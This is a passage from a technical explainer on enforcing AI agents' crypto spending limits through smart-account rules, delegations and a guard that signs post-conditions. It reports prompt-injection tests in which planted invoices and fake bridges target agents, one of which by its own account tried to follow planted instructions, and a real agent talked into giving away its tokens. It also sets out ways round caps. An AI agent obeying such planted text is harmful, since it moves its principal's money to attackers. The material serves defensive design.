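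Wallets also differ in the rules they support. In another example in ERC-7715, a wallet can put an expiry time on an ether allowance but not on an allowance for tokens such as USDC, so the firm could not set its 30-day limit there. ERC-7715 does not specify how a wallet enforces a permission, and it acknowledges that users have to trust the wallet's software to do so correctly.

### Passing a permission to a second agent

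Suppose the purchasing agent leaves small orders to a second agent, which should be able to pay one of the three suppliers up to 50 USDC. In MetaMask's framework, the purchasing agent signs its own delegation, which refers to the one it received from the firm. The second agent submits both delegations when it pays. The manager checks the firm's signature on one and the purchasing agent's on the other, and runs the conditions of both.

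Let *C*₁ be the set of payments that the firm's delegation allows and *C*₂ the set that the purchasing agent's delegation allows. The second agent can make only the payments in

*C*₁ ∩ *C*₂

which can never contain anything outside *C*₁. The manager does not have to work out whether the new conditions are narrower than the old ones. If the purchasing agent signed a delegation for 10,000 USDC to any recipient, the second agent would still be held to the firm's 200 USDC and three suppliers.

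A manager that checked only the last delegation in the chain would remove this protection. The purchasing agent, or anyone who had taken control of it, could sign a permissive delegation to a new address and use that address to bypass every limit the firm had set.

The running total matters as much as the conditions. If each new delegation had only its own daily total, the purchasing agent could pass its daily limit of 1,000 USDC to each of ten other agents, and together they could spend 10,000 a day without any of them exceeding its limit. MetaMask's enforcers avoid this by recording spending under a hash of the delegation that contains the cap. All ten agents would have to submit the firm's original delegation, so all their payments would count towards the same 1,000 USDC.

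ERC-7710 does not cover passing permissions on. A wallet can follow the proposal without guaranteeing any of this, so the firm has to check how its delegation manager treats a chain of delegations.

### What each rule has to store

Xia and colleagues express the aim of a permission system in the notation used earlier, where *P* is the policy and δ calculates the next state of the chain. For every agent *a*, transaction *t* and state *s*,

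*P*(*a*, *t*, *s*) = deny ⟹ δ(*s*, *t*) has no value.

A forbidden transaction must not change anything, and an agent must not be able to get around this by combining several transactions that are each allowed. A rule can take earlier payments into account only if a contract keeps a record of them, and some types of rule need more recorded than others.

| Rule | Fixed when the firm grants the permission | Updated with each payment |
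|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of contracts and functions | Address of the USDC contract and the code of its transfer function | Nothing |
| Allowlist of recipients | Three suppliers' addresses | Nothing |
| Cap per payment | 200 USDC | Nothing |
| Cap per period | 1,000 USDC, the length of the period and its starting point | Amount spent and the period it belongs to |
| Expiry | End time | Nothing |
| Rate limit | Maximum number of payments and the length of the period | Number of payments and the period they belong to |
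| Second signature | Threshold and the second signer's address | Nothing, or a running total if the threshold applies to a sum |

With a session key, the account usually stores both the fixed and the changing data. With a delegation, only the changing data has to be on the chain. The fixed data can stay in the signed message, which the agent submits each time it uses the delegation. The agent cannot alter the fixed data without invalidating the firm's signature.

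Allowlists need to specify functions as well as the contract's address. The USDC contract also has an approve function, which lets another address withdraw tokens later. A call to approve moves no money, so a cap that counts only transfers would not include it. The later withdrawal would not pass through the firm's account, and it could happen even after the agent's permission had expired. MetaMask's *Caveats reference* therefore lists separate conditions for contracts and functions. The firm would allow only the transfer function, whose four-byte code is 0xa9059cbb.

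To restrict recipients, the firm has to use a condition that compares the recipient's address in the transaction's data field with a fixed value. Each condition accepts only one address, so covering three suppliers this way takes three delegations. If the firm signed all three directly to the agent, each would have its own running total, and the agent could spend 3,000 USDC a day instead of 1,000. To keep a single cap, the firm can first delegate 1,000 USDC a day to another account of its own, which then passes the permission on to the agent through three narrower delegations. Spending under all three counts toward the original cap. A custom enforcer that stores a list of suppliers would also work.

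A cap per payment is the easiest rule to program, because the contract only compares two numbers. By itself it gives little protection, since the agent can make another payment immediately. It is also easy to confuse with a cap on the total. MetaMask's erc20TransferAmount condition, for example, sets one maximum for all payments made under a delegation. If the firm used it for its limit of 200 USDC per payment, the agent could spend only 200 USDC in total. The firm would notice this mistake quickly, but a mistake that allowed too much spending could stay hidden until someone exploited it.

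A cap per period can use fixed windows or a steady flow. MetaMask's fixed windows run from a start time that the firm chooses, and any amount left at the end of a window is lost. In the alternative, which MetaMask calls streaming, the allowance grows every second. If *I* is the initial amount, *r* the rate, *t*₀ the start and *M* the maximum, the agent can spend

min(*M*, *I* + *r*(*t* − *t*₀)) − amount already spent

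at time *t*. A rate of 1,000 USDC a day is about 0.0116 USDC a second. This has no sudden reset at midnight, but unused allowance accumulates. An agent that had spent nothing for a week could pay out about 7,000 USDC at once, provided *M* was at least that high.

To enforce an expiry, the contract compares the end time with the block's timestamp. MetaMask gives the example of a 10 USDC allowance that lasts seven days. Nothing happens on the chain when the seven days end, but the next request fails.

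A rate limit restricts how many payments an agent can make, whatever their size. MetaMask's version counts uses over the whole life of a delegation, so a limit of ten payments an hour would need a different enforcer. Such counters miss failed attempts, because when a transaction reverts, the nodes also undo the increase in the counter. An ERC-4337 account could include failed attempts by counting during validation, because a failure in the execution loop does not undo what the account recorded in the validation loop.

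The firm might also want to allow payments above 200 USDC if its finance manager agrees. The account would then require signatures from both the agent's key and the manager's key on the same operation. Because both signatures cover the recipient and the amount, the agent cannot attach the manager's approval to a different payment. But it could avoid the manager by splitting a bill for 600 USDC into three payments of 200. Applying the threshold to the day's total prevents this, but requires the account to keep another running total. The second signature also adds no protection if the agent's software can use both keys.

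### ERC-8196 and the outside risk score

The rules so far concern the payment. *ERC-8196* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) adds a rule about the agent. Before acting, the account must look up the agent's risk score under ERC-8126, a related standard for checking agents, and must not act if the score is too high. *ERC-8196* also defines a policy that names the agent, lists the actions and contracts it may use and the contracts it may not, and sets a maximum value per transaction, an optional daily maximum, and the policy's start and end times.

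The field that sets this threshold, minVerificationScore, has a misleading name. ERC-8126 scores run from 0 to 100, and lower scores mean lower risk. The specification requires the account to reject an action if the agent's score exceeds the field's value, so the field sets a maximum. A value of 20 admits agents with scores from 0 to 20. Someone at the firm who wanted to be strict might go by the name and enter 80, which would admit agents with scores up to 80. A programmer who went by the name and implemented the field as a minimum would make a worse mistake, because the account would then reject the safest agents and accept the riskiest.

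The policy sets no maximum age for the score. The account retrieves the latest one, which may be months old. Cronian and Johnson call for a recent check before the firm delegates anything, but they don't define "recent".

The spending limits are a bigger problem for the purchasing agent. ERC-8196 states both limits in wei, the smallest unit of ether, but a USDC transfer sends no ether and has its amount in the data field. Payments of 150 USDC and 150,000 USDC therefore both have an ether value of zero, which is below any limit. The list of permitted contracts does not help either, because it would contain the USDC contract and not the suppliers. An account could decode the data field and apply its own limits, but the standard does not require this or provide fields for it.

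Other programs can read only part of a policy through the standard function, which returns the agent, the owner, the maximum per transaction, the end date and whether the policy is active. The function omits the permitted contracts, the daily limit and the score threshold, so a supplier's software could not use it to check whether the purchasing agent was allowed to pay that supplier.

ERC-8196 also addresses a risk that spending rules don't cover. Because a language model's output varies, a dishonest company hosting the agent could run it repeatedly and submit only the answer the company liked. To make this harder, the standard has the agent commit to a random value and reveal it later. Cronian and Johnson concede that some risk remains and recommend several independent hosts for valuable agents. The account also keeps a log in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so later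 changes can be detected.

### The purchasing agent's rule and its worst case

The firm's rule fits in a few lines of pseudocode. The contract stores the agent's key, the suppliers, the start and end of the permission, and two changing values, *day* and *spent*.

```
on request (signer, contract, function, recipient, amount):
    require signer = agent_key
    require start <= now and now < start + 30 days
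    require contract = USDC and function = transfer
    require recipient is in suppliers
    require amount <= 200

    today = floor(now / 86400)
    if today is not day:
        day = today
        spent = 0
    require spent + amount <= 1000

    spent = spent + amount
    call USDC.transfer(recipient, amount)
```

If any "require" fails, the whole request reverts. Block times count seconds since the start of 1970 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and a day has 86,400 seconds, so *today* is the number of the current UTC day. In New York, that day starts at seven or eight in the evening, but a firm there can shift the start by storing an offset.

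The daily cap limits spending in each calendar day rather than in every 24-hour period. An agent could make five payments of 200 USDC just before midnight and five more just after, spending 2,000 USDC within minutes without breaking the rule.

The total for the whole permission is also higher than it seems. If the firm grants the permission at noon on 1 June, it ends at noon on 1 July and so spans 31 calendar days. The contract allows the full 1,000 USDC on each day, including the two half days, so the agent can spend 31,000 USDC. Only a permission that begins exactly at midnight stays within 30 calendar days. Even then, writing "now <= end" instead of "now < end" would allow a payment in the first second of the next day.

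If the firm runs two copies of the agent, gives each its own key and has the contract keep a separate total for each key, both figures double, to 4,000 USDC around midnight and 62,000 USDC over the life of the permission. The firm can also double the limits by accident if it renews a delegation early. MetaMask's *Allowance exceeded* explains that a new delegation with the same parameters as the old one shares its running total, and may fail at once because that allowance is already spent. The page recommends adding a different random number, or salt, which gives the new delegation a fresh allowance. If the old delegation has not yet expired, the agent can then use both allowances.

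| Design | Most the agent can spend within minutes | Most it can spend in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar days, one total | 2,000 USDC | 31,000 USDC |
| Calendar days, two keys with separate totals | 4,000 USDC | 62,000 USDC |
| 24-hour windows that begin with the permission | 2,000 USDC | 30,000 USDC |
| Any period of 24 hours, one total | 1,000 USDC | 30,000 USDC |

MetaMask's windows can begin when the permission starts, which removes the extra day but not the double payment at each reset. To remove both, the contract has to record the time and amount of every payment in the last 24 hours and add up the amounts at each request, which uses more storage and gas. The firm could instead keep the calendar days and add a total cap of 30,000 USDC, which needs only one more running total. Or it could halve the daily cap to 500 USDC, which would limit the agent's spending around midnight to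 1,000 USDC but might leave it unable to pay every bill on busy days.

These sums exclude fees and are correct only if the contract works as written. They also don't show whether the payments were sensible. But because of the allowlist, the whole 31,000 USDC would go to three companies that the firm knows and can ask for a refund. Without the allowlist, the money could go to an anonymous address, and the firm would probably never recover it.

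### Standards and wallets in use

When Xia and colleagues surveyed the field in May 2026, only 2 of the 13 standards written specifically for AI agents had reached Final, the status for a stable specification. Among the more general standards, EIP-7702 was Final and ERC-4337 was still under review. ERC-7710 and ERC-7715 were drafts in April.

ERC-8196 is now Final, but its text changed considerably before it was finalized. The June 2026 version on Ethereum's standards site required every agent to be registered under ERC-8004 before an account could use a policy for it. The final version drops this requirement and identifies the agent by its ERC-8126 number.

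A standard's status is a poor guide to how widely it is used. Xia and colleagues note that companies already run many drafts in live products, and OpenZeppelin, which publishes a library of smart contracts, calls ERC-4337 widely adopted although it was not final in May. A final standard can also have gaps. The final text of ERC-8196 has no field for a limit in USDC.

Several current wallets let a contract enforce an agent's limits. MetaMask has granted ERC-7715 permissions since version 13.23.0, such as letting an application spend 10 USDC a day for a month. TokenPocket tells developers to send payments through a delegation manager, using the same redeemDelegations function as MetaMask. The agent's software needs the private key of the address named in the permission, so anyone who copies that key can spend up to the same limits.

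Dynamic, which provides wallets for other companies' applications, combines the two approaches. Several parties hold shares of the owner's key and sign together off-chain. The delegation manager then checks the resulting signature on-chain, and the agent acts within the delegation's conditions. The contract limits only the agent, so anyone who can get the parties to sign with the owner's key can issue a new delegation with higher limits or no limits.

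MetaMask's documentation says that the function createOpenDelegation creates an "open" delegation, which names no recipient, so any account can redeem it. Dynamic's guide instead recommends the function for delegations without restrictions, and says to use them only in trusted settings, such as with agent wallets that the developer controls. A developer who relied on Dynamic's description might believe that only their own agent could use the delegation, when anybody who obtained a copy could.

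Wallets that apply limits on the company's servers can show the same settings on screen, and an ERC-7715 request does not reveal which kind of wallet will answer it. Algithami proposes a common "Policy Decision Record" that would let outsiders audit how a system applied its policy. For now, the firm can look up its account's address on the chain. If the address has no contract code, nothing on the chain limits what its key can sign. If it has code, the firm must still check which keys the code restricts, because an account converted under EIP-7702 looks like a smart account but its original key remains unlimited.

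## What an on-chain check guarantees about a transaction

Once the firm's rule is in the account's code, the chain should reject any transaction that the policy *P* denies. Xia and colleagues class this condition as an invariant that contracts can in principle enforce, so an account that lets a denied transaction through has an engineering fault. But the condition doesn't cover transactions that *P* allows, and a firm can lose money through those too.

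### Sequences of permitted payments

Xia and colleagues want the condition to cover combinations of permitted transactions, but their formula deals with only one transaction in one state. Suppose the firm had capped each payment at 200 USDC but forgotten to cap the daily total. The agent could make 25 payments in an hour, totaling 5,000 USDC. *P* would return "allow" each time, so the condition would hold, but the firm would still lose five times what it meant to risk in a day.

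How much history a rule needs can be stated exactly. Let *h* be a history of transactions, *s*(*h*) the stored values it leaves behind, and *R*(*h*, *t*) the verdict that the firm wants on *t* after that history. The account can enforce *R* exactly only if, for any two histories *h* and *h*′ and any *t*,

*s*(*h*) = *s*(*h*′) ⟹ *R*(*h*, *t*) = *R*(*h*′, *t*)

The code can enforce a rule about a sequence of payments only if the account stores the history that the rule depends on. If two histories leave the same records, the code must treat the next payment the same way after both. If the account keeps a running total, a day of heavy spending leaves a different record from a day without any, so the code can treat the next payment differently.

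Some rules require the account to store much more history than a daily cap does. To avoid paying the same invoice twice, the account would need a list of every invoice number already paid, which grows for as long as the account is in use. The agent would also have to put the right invoice number in each request.

Permitted steps can also add up to a forbidden result inside a single transaction. Xia and colleagues describe an audit by the security company Quantstamp of a smart account with session keys and token spending limits. The auditors found that a session key could drain the account, because a check that ran before execution was written as if the account's data would not change across several calls. Suppose the agent has spent 800 USDC today and submits three payments of 200 together. If the code checks each payment against the stored total of 800 before it carries out any of them,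 all three pass and the day's total reaches 1,400. In a second serious fault, all session keys shared the same permissions because the code miscalculated their storage location.

These faults violate the condition itself because the chain produced a result the policy forbade, whereas the forgotten daily total broke no rule in the policy. Testing the code against its specification can reveal a fault like the Quantstamp one, but to find a missing rule, someone has to compare the specification with what the firm wanted. According to Xia and colleagues, no tools yet exist for proving how several permission modules behave together.

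### Rules that a run-time check can enforce

A smart account that checks each request cannot enforce some rules, even with perfect code and unlimited storage. Such an account is a kind of monitor, a mechanism that watches a program step by step and stops it when the next step would break a rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proves that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules stating that some bad thing never happens.

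His proof rests on what a monitor can know. Call a complete or partial run of the program σ, and let *Q*(σ) mean that the run is acceptable. An enforceable rule has to meet three requirements:

1. *Q* judges each run by itself, without reference to what the program might have done in other runs.
2. If a partial run is unacceptable, every continuation of it is unacceptable too. The monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will put it right.
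3. Every unacceptable run becomes unacceptable after a finite number of steps, so that there is a point at which the monitor can stop it.

The daily cap meets all three conditions. Once the agent has spent 1,200 USDC in a day, nothing later can undo the violation, and the payment to stop is the one that crossed the limit. Basin et al. (2012), summarizing Schneider's result, note that rules that depend on earlier actions belong to this class in general.

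The rule "The supplier must deliver after it has been paid" fails the third requirement. Delivery could still come however long the firm has waited, so no finite run proves a violation. In a similar example from Schneider, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except serving that customer, but the seller can stop altogether and never provide the service.

"Deliver within 14 days" has a definite moment of failure, so a contract can refuse further payments to the supplier once day 14 is over, but it cannot make the goods arrive on time. Schneider points out that a monitor cannot enforce a limit in seconds, because it cannot stop time from passing.

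The contract also can't check a payment's purpose, but for a different reason. If someone persuades the agent by email to place a useless order, the payment request can be identical to one for goods the firm needs, so the contract must approve both or reject both.

A rule that text from strangers must not affect payments fails the first requirement, because checking whether the email made a difference requires knowing what the agent would have paid without it, which is a fact about another run. Schneider shows that the same is true of all rules about the flow of information. Mechanisms said to enforce them actually enforce something stricter. A fixed list of suppliers is one such stricter rule. It keeps an email from adding a new recipient, but it also blocks a new supplier that the firm would have been happy to pay.

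Even a safety property is enforceable only under certain assumptions. Schneider lists three: the monitor must be able to stop the program, it must observe every relevant step, and the program must not be able to alter the monitor's records. A smart account can meet the first and third, because the nodes cancel a reverted request and only the contract can change its counters. Whether the account observes every step depends on the firm. If an old key or an earlier token approval can be used to move the USDC without passing through the rule, even a correct rule may not protect the money.

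### What a revert adds

Schneider's monitors check each step before it runs and cannot undo it afterwards. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) examines monitors that can hold back a program's actions and release them later. The program runs as if its actions had taken effect, while the monitor waits until the whole series is acceptable before making it visible. Such a monitor can enforce all-or-nothing rules, which allow a finished series of actions but not a half-finished one. These rules fail Schneider's second requirement, so an ordinary monitor cannot enforce them exactly.

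A revert gives contracts much the same power. Suppose the firm buys a software licence that exists as a token. If it pays before receiving the licence, it briefly has neither the money nor the licence, and a monitor that checks each step would have to allow or block that. A contract can run both steps, check at the end that the licence has arrived, and revert everything if it has not. The contract cannot force the seller to hand over the licence, but it can ensure that the firm does not pay for a licence it never receives.

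This works only for effects that the monitor can hold back. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email, which has no effect until it leaves the system, after which nobody can recall it. For the same reason, a revert cannot undo a shipment of paper that is already on its way to a warehouse.

What a check can guarantee also depends on where it runs. *Transaction Monitoring of Smart Contracts* (Capretto, Ceresa and Sánchez, 2022) proves that on Ethereum and most other blockchains, a contract that others call cannot test a condition on the whole transaction. Its example is a flash loan, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction. A lender can hand over 100 tokens, wait for control to return and then check its balance. But this also rejects an honest borrower who takes 100 tokens from one lender and 200 from another, invests all 300 and repays both at the end. When the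 first lender checks, the borrower has not yet repaid, and the lender cannot determine whether repayment will follow. If it skips the check, it may get no later chance to reject the transaction.

For the purchasing agent, the firm's own account should therefore start the series of calls and run the last check after they have all returned. The USDC contract could not run that check because it is called partway through. Capretto and colleagues propose two small additions to the blockchain that would remove this restriction: an instruction that lets a contract check whether it is being called for the first time in the transaction, and a flag that makes the transaction fail if it is still set at the end.

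*Monitoring the Future of Smart Contracts* (Capretto, Ceresa and Sánchez, 2024) proposes a chain on which a transaction can stay pending until later ones decide whether it succeeds. Every contract sets in advance what happens if no decision comes within a fixed window, so no transaction stays pending forever. The design would be built into optimistic rollups, networks that run transactions outside Ethereum and already wait about a week for challenges before results become permanent. The supplier would have to wait to be sure of keeping its money, and so would everyone it paid with that money in the meantime. With a window of *k* transactions, the system may have to track up to 2^(*k*+1) − 1 possible states.

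### State drift

Before signing a transaction, many wallets run it on a copy of the chain and show the result. The chain may change between this check and the transaction's execution, which is called state drift. In the notation used so far, *P*(*a*, *t*, *s*) = allow does not imply *P*(*a*, *t*, *s*′) = allow for a later state *s*′.

Drift poses little risk to the firm's rule for USDC payments, because the account applies the rule during execution, to a request that already contains the recipient and the amount. The risk is greater when the result depends on other contracts. Suppose the firm keeps part of its money in ether and the agent has to exchange some for USDC before it can pay. It would use a pool, a contract that holds two tokens and sets the price from the quantities it has left, so each purchase makes the next one more expensive. In a sandwich attack, someone who sees the agent's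 pending exchange buys USDC first, lets the agent buy at the higher price, and then sells at a profit. The agent's request hasn't changed since the wallet checked it, but the firm receives less USDC.

A contract's owner can also change how it behaves after the check. If the pool is upgradeable, its administrator can replace the code. Some tokens let their owner raise the transfer fee from zero to 90%. An allowlist doesn't detect either change because the contract's address stays the same.

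Proving in advance that all the contracts involved in a transaction are safe is hardly practical. The 2024 proposal *Theorem-Carrying Transactions* describes Ethereum as a single program of about 1.45 million objects that anyone, including attackers, can extend. It concludes that analysing the code beforehand is inadequate at this scale, and argues that the platform should ensure that contracts have the properties their developers state.

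### How Proof-Gated Signing works

*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents' transactions. The system uses post-conditions, which are tests that a wallet contract runs after a transaction's steps. If the result is outside set bounds, the contract reverts every step. Exchanges already offer a simple post-condition, a minimum amount that the buyer must receive. But the agent usually chooses that minimum, and a misled agent can set it to zero. In Ghosh's design, a separate program called the guard calculates the bounds and holds the signing key.

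The guard deals with a proposed transaction in four steps:

1. It runs the transaction on a copy of the chain and records what happens to the wallet's balances, to permissions for others to withdraw tokens, and to the ownership of contracts that belong to the wallet.
2. It tests the recorded effects against a policy for every price within a band around the current one, because the guard's price information may be slightly wrong.
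3. It works out post-conditions and proves that any result within them also satisfies the policy. If it cannot prove this, it tries tighter post-conditions, and refuses to sign if those fail too.
4. It signs a call that contains both the transaction and the post-conditions. The wallet carries out the transaction, tests the result and reverts everything if a test fails.

The guard's proofs come from an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that break a rule or shows that none exist. Ghosh concedes that a few hand-written comparisons would be enough for the tested policy, but prefers a solver because it could also handle more complicated ones.

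The policy limits unexplained loss. Let Δ*ₐ* be the change in the wallet's balance of asset *a*, π*ₐ* the amount paid to approved recipients, and *pₐ* the price. The loss is

*L* = −Σ Δ*ₐpₐ* − Σ π*ₐpₐ*

A payment of 150 USDC to an approved supplier lowers the balance by 150, and the check counts all 150 as explained, so *L* is zero. For other transactions, *L* may be at most 3% of the value leaving the wallet plus $25, and losses in one session may total at most $5,000. Separate rules forbid sending value to ordinary accounts that are not approved recipients, leaving withdrawal permissions with untrusted contracts, giving away ownership of a contract, and moving tokens that have no listed price.

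Suppose the agent sells 4 ether at $2,500 each and the simulation shows that the wallet would receive 9,950 USDC. With USDC at $1, the loss is $50. Ghosh's tests allow each price to be off by 0.5%, so in the worst case ether is worth $2,512.50 and USDC is worth $0.995. The wallet would then give up ether worth $10,050 and receive USDC worth $9,900.25, a loss of $149.75, well below the limit of $326.50.

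The tests also let the amount received fall by up to 1% from the simulated figure, so the guard sets a minimum of 9,850.5 USDC. At the worst prices, receiving that minimum would mean a loss of about $248.75, which is within the limit, so the guard signs. The wallet reverts the exchange if a sandwich attack would leave the firm with 9,700 USDC, but if the attack would leave 9,860, the exchange goes through and the firm receives 90 USDC less than simulated.

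### The theorem and its assumptions

By Ghosh's theorem, any transaction that completes through this procedure satisfies the loss policy at every price in the band, whatever happened on the chain between simulation and execution. After such a transaction, approved recipients have received at least the amounts credited to them, withdrawal permissions covered by a check are no larger than in the simulation, and the wallet still owns its contracts.

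The argument is short. Let *c* be the list of minimum changes in the balances. The solver has shown that

Δ ≥ *c* ⟹ the loss policy holds at every price in the band

and the wallet reverts unless Δ ≥ *c*. Since the wallet tests Δ in the same transaction that produced it, no other transaction can come between the result and the test. The theorem says nothing about whether the transaction will go through. An attacker can deliberately cause reverts, so that the agent fails at its task and wastes fees.

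The theorem applies only if the guard's and wallet's code is correct, the tokens report balances truthfully, the real prices lie within the band, and the policy expresses what the owner wants. The agent must also have no access to the signing key, because the prototype's wallet has a second function that runs transactions without post-conditions, and an agent with the key could call it.

The chain's nodes enforce only the post-conditions attached to each transaction. The 3% limit, the running session total and the list of approved recipients exist only in the guard, which runs on an ordinary computer. If an intruder took over the guard, the wallet would accept whatever post-conditions the intruder signed, including none. A firm could also put its daily cap and list of suppliers in the account, so that these limits would hold even if the guard were compromised.

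The theorem does not cover assets that the guard does not track, such as NFTs. It also does not cover signed messages that never pass through the wallet as transactions but let someone else withdraw tokens later.

### The 260 scenarios

Ghosh tested the system on a local blockchain with simplified exchanges and a wallet holding about $1.85 million. The test used 260 scripted scenarios, with ten variants of each of 26 types. In 140 of them, an unprotected wallet loses money to an attacker or loses ownership of a contract. The other 120 are harmless tasks such as trades and payments. Ghosh compared the full system with an allowlist and with a version of the guard that simulates and tests the policy but adds no post-conditions.

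| | Allowlist | Simulation and policy | Proof-Gated Signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdirected transactions prevented, of 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Drift attacks prevented, of 50 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Slow drains prevented, of 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| All harmful scenarios prevented, of 140 | 100 (71.4%) | 81 (57.9%) | 131 (93.6%) |
| Harmless scenarios passed, of 120 | 100 (83.3%) | 117 (97.5%) | 117 (97.5%) |
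| Attackers' total gain | $558,000 | $855,000 | $42,000 |

With no defence, the attackers gained $12.18 million. The misdirected transactions include invoices paid to the wrong address, fake exchanges and requests to hand over ownership. All three defences stopped every one of them, so post-conditions did better only against the drift attacks. The allowlist stopped ten of the drift attacks only because the firm had not approved the upgradeable pool.

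The wallet reverted 40 of the 50 drift attacks. In the other ten, the attacker could read the post-conditions in the pending transaction and push the price as far as they allowed. No attacker made a profit this way, because the pool's 0.3% fee on each trade consumed any gain possible within the 1% tolerance. The same attacker gained between $13,300 and $32,300 each time against an unprotected wallet. The attack could be profitable with lower fees or a wider tolerance. Ghosh estimates that an informed attacker can generally take up to about 1% of the incoming amount, the same as the tolerance.

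The first version of the guard credited a payment with the amount sent instead of the amount received, a mistake that an auditor noticed and one group of drift attacks exposed. No solver would have caught it, because the proof itself was about the wrong quantity. If a token's owner raised the transfer fee after the check, the wallet sent exactly what the simulation had shown, but the recipient got only 10% to 70% of it. The shortfall did not show in the wallet's own balance, so Ghosh added a test of the recipient's balance. Without that test, all ten attacks of this type succeeded.

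The post-conditions added a median of about 41,000 gas, or 46%, to these small transactions. That is about one dollar at 10 gwei per unit of gas and $2,500 per ether. The guard took about 0.16 seconds for a typical decision. It refused three harmless exchanges of more than $100,000. Their costs, 2.2% to 2.6%, were within the 3% limit at the actual prices but would have exceeded it at the worst prices in the band.

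### In-policy loss

In all nine attacks that got through, the agent made 20 to 30 exchanges at a pool that paid slightly too little, losing about 1.8% each time. The policy allowed losses of up to 3%, so each exchange was acceptable by itself. This is in-policy loss, meaning harm from transactions that each satisfy the written rules. A check that looks at each transaction separately can't prevent it without also rejecting legitimate trades with the same loss.

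The session budget modestly limited the damage. The attacker gained between $4,530 and $4,760 in each of the nine cases, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 from an unprotected wallet. However, a new session would start with a new budget.

Honest use also consumes the budget, because the guard counts ordinary trading costs as losses. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 random harmless transactions each, and the budget ran out in three of them, after 23 to 31 transactions. Across all five, 183 of 200 transactions passed. When pool prices could move away from the guard's fixed prices, only 155 did. A smaller budget would protect the firm better from a slow drain, but the agent would have to stop sooner.

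The purchasing agent is more likely to lose money within policy by placing a needless order with an approved supplier. Ghosh's session budget would not limit this loss, because payments to approved recipients count as explained. Only a cap on payments to each recipient, or the firm's own limit of 1,000 USDC a day, would restrict the total.

### A language model as reviewer

Many developers propose having a second language model review an agent's transactions. Ghosh showed Claude Opus 5.5 the task and the decoded transaction for 120 of the scenarios, half of them harmful, and asked it to allow or deny each one. In a second run, the model also saw the simulated result. It prevented 58.3% of the attacks in both runs, while Proof-Gated Signing prevented 93.3% of them.

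The simulation changed which attacks the model caught. The model recognised one of five fake exchanges without the simulation and all five with it, because the simulation showed the bad payout. But it approved two of the five upgradeable-pool transactions without the simulation and all five with it, because the pool still worked properly when the simulation ran. Ghosh considers this second result the most important lesson for oversight of agents, but it rests on three changed answers from one model. The mechanism is still plausible, because a clean preview looks like evidence of safety to any reviewer who forgets that the chain can change after the simulation.

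The model also flagged risks that the guard does not check for. It rejected all five large exchanges in which the agent had set the minimum amount to zero, before any price had moved and without a simulation. It also rejected harmless exchanges with a minimum of zero. A firm could use the model to look for requests that make no sense for the task and the wallet to test the result.

Ghosh also ran 20 episodes in which a live agent, either Claude Opus or Claude Haiku, operated the wallet. Each model carried out ten tasks, six of which contained planted instructions. Both models ignored a false invoice and a fake exchange. Both proposed a deposit into a fake bridge, a service that claims to move money to another blockchain, and the guard refused both deposits. By its own account, Haiku also tried to follow two other planted instructions, but a safety filter in the software that ran the agent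 blocked those calls before they reached the guard. The agents knew they were on a test chain, which may have made them more careful.

The guard cannot distinguish the fake bridge from a real one. It would refuse both, because both take money without an immediate return. A firm that wanted to use a real bridge would have to add it to a list of approved recipients, and would then depend on whoever checked the list.

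### How far the results carry over

Ghosh designed both the defence and the attacks, and says that the 93.6% does not estimate how well the system would work in practice. The figure depends heavily on the mix of scenarios. It would have been 100% without the slow drains and much lower with more of them. Rerunning all 1,300 tests gave identical results, but this shows only that the software is deterministic. The preprint dates from September 2026, and no independent test of the system seems to have appeared so far.

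The tests also don't show how much drift matters on the live network. Ghosh's pools were simpler than real ones, the guard's price information never changed, and the attacks were scripted. Ghosh did not measure how often real transactions turn out differently from their simulation. If harmful drift is rare for the payments a firm makes, an allowlist would give the firm most of the same protection at lower cost. This is probably true for an agent that only sends USDC to three known suppliers. The theorem is more useful to an agent that trades, because the result of almost every transaction it makes depends on what others do in the same few seconds.

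Reports of losses by real agents reveal little about what on-chain checks guarantee, because they seldom establish which rules were in force. In February 2026 the developer Nik Pash gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to turn this into $1 million. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply. According to ForkLog, a user asked the agent for 4 SOL to pay for an uncle's tetanus treatment, and the agent sent him all of its tokens, worth about $250,000. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) gives a higher value and attributes the transfer to a crash that erased the agent's knowledge of its balance.

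It is unclear whether any contract limited what the wallet could send, so the case is not confirmed as a loss that occurred within a contract's limits. But a cap stated in SOL would not have covered the tokens, which arrived after Pash had set up the wallet. A list of approved recipients that applied to every token would have stopped the transfer, and so would Ghosh's rule against moving tokens without a listed price.

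## Keys, upgrades and revocation

The firm's rule applies only to payments that pass through the code containing it. A smart account may have other ways to move its USDC, such as a second key or a signed message, and payments made that way are not checked against the caps or the list of suppliers. Xia and colleagues' formal model gives each agent a set of keys, so a policy protects the account only if it holds for every key in the set.

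A chain of delegations can only narrow a permission, but separate routes to the same money widen it. If *U*₁ is the set of transfers that the firm's rule allows, and *U*₂ to *Uₙ* are the sets that other routes allow, the account as a whole allows

*U*₁ ∪ *U*₂ ∪ … ∪ *Uₙ*

A single unlimited route makes the whole account unlimited.

### Routes around the rule

Someone has to administer the account, so it usually has an owner's key as well as the agent's. An account converted under EIP-7702 always has an owner's key, which is the account's original key. If a developer leaves the owner's key in a settings file on the agent's server, anyone who breaks into that server can take it.

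The owner may be able to change the policy without changing the code. Adding a fourth address to the list of suppliers takes one transaction, and the contract then enforces the new list as strictly as the old one. Anyone who can edit the list can send money to any address, up to the caps, and anyone who can also edit the caps can send all of the money.

Many smart accounts consist of two contracts. A small one holds the money and stores the address of a larger one, which contains the rules. Whoever can change the stored address can replace all the rules at once.

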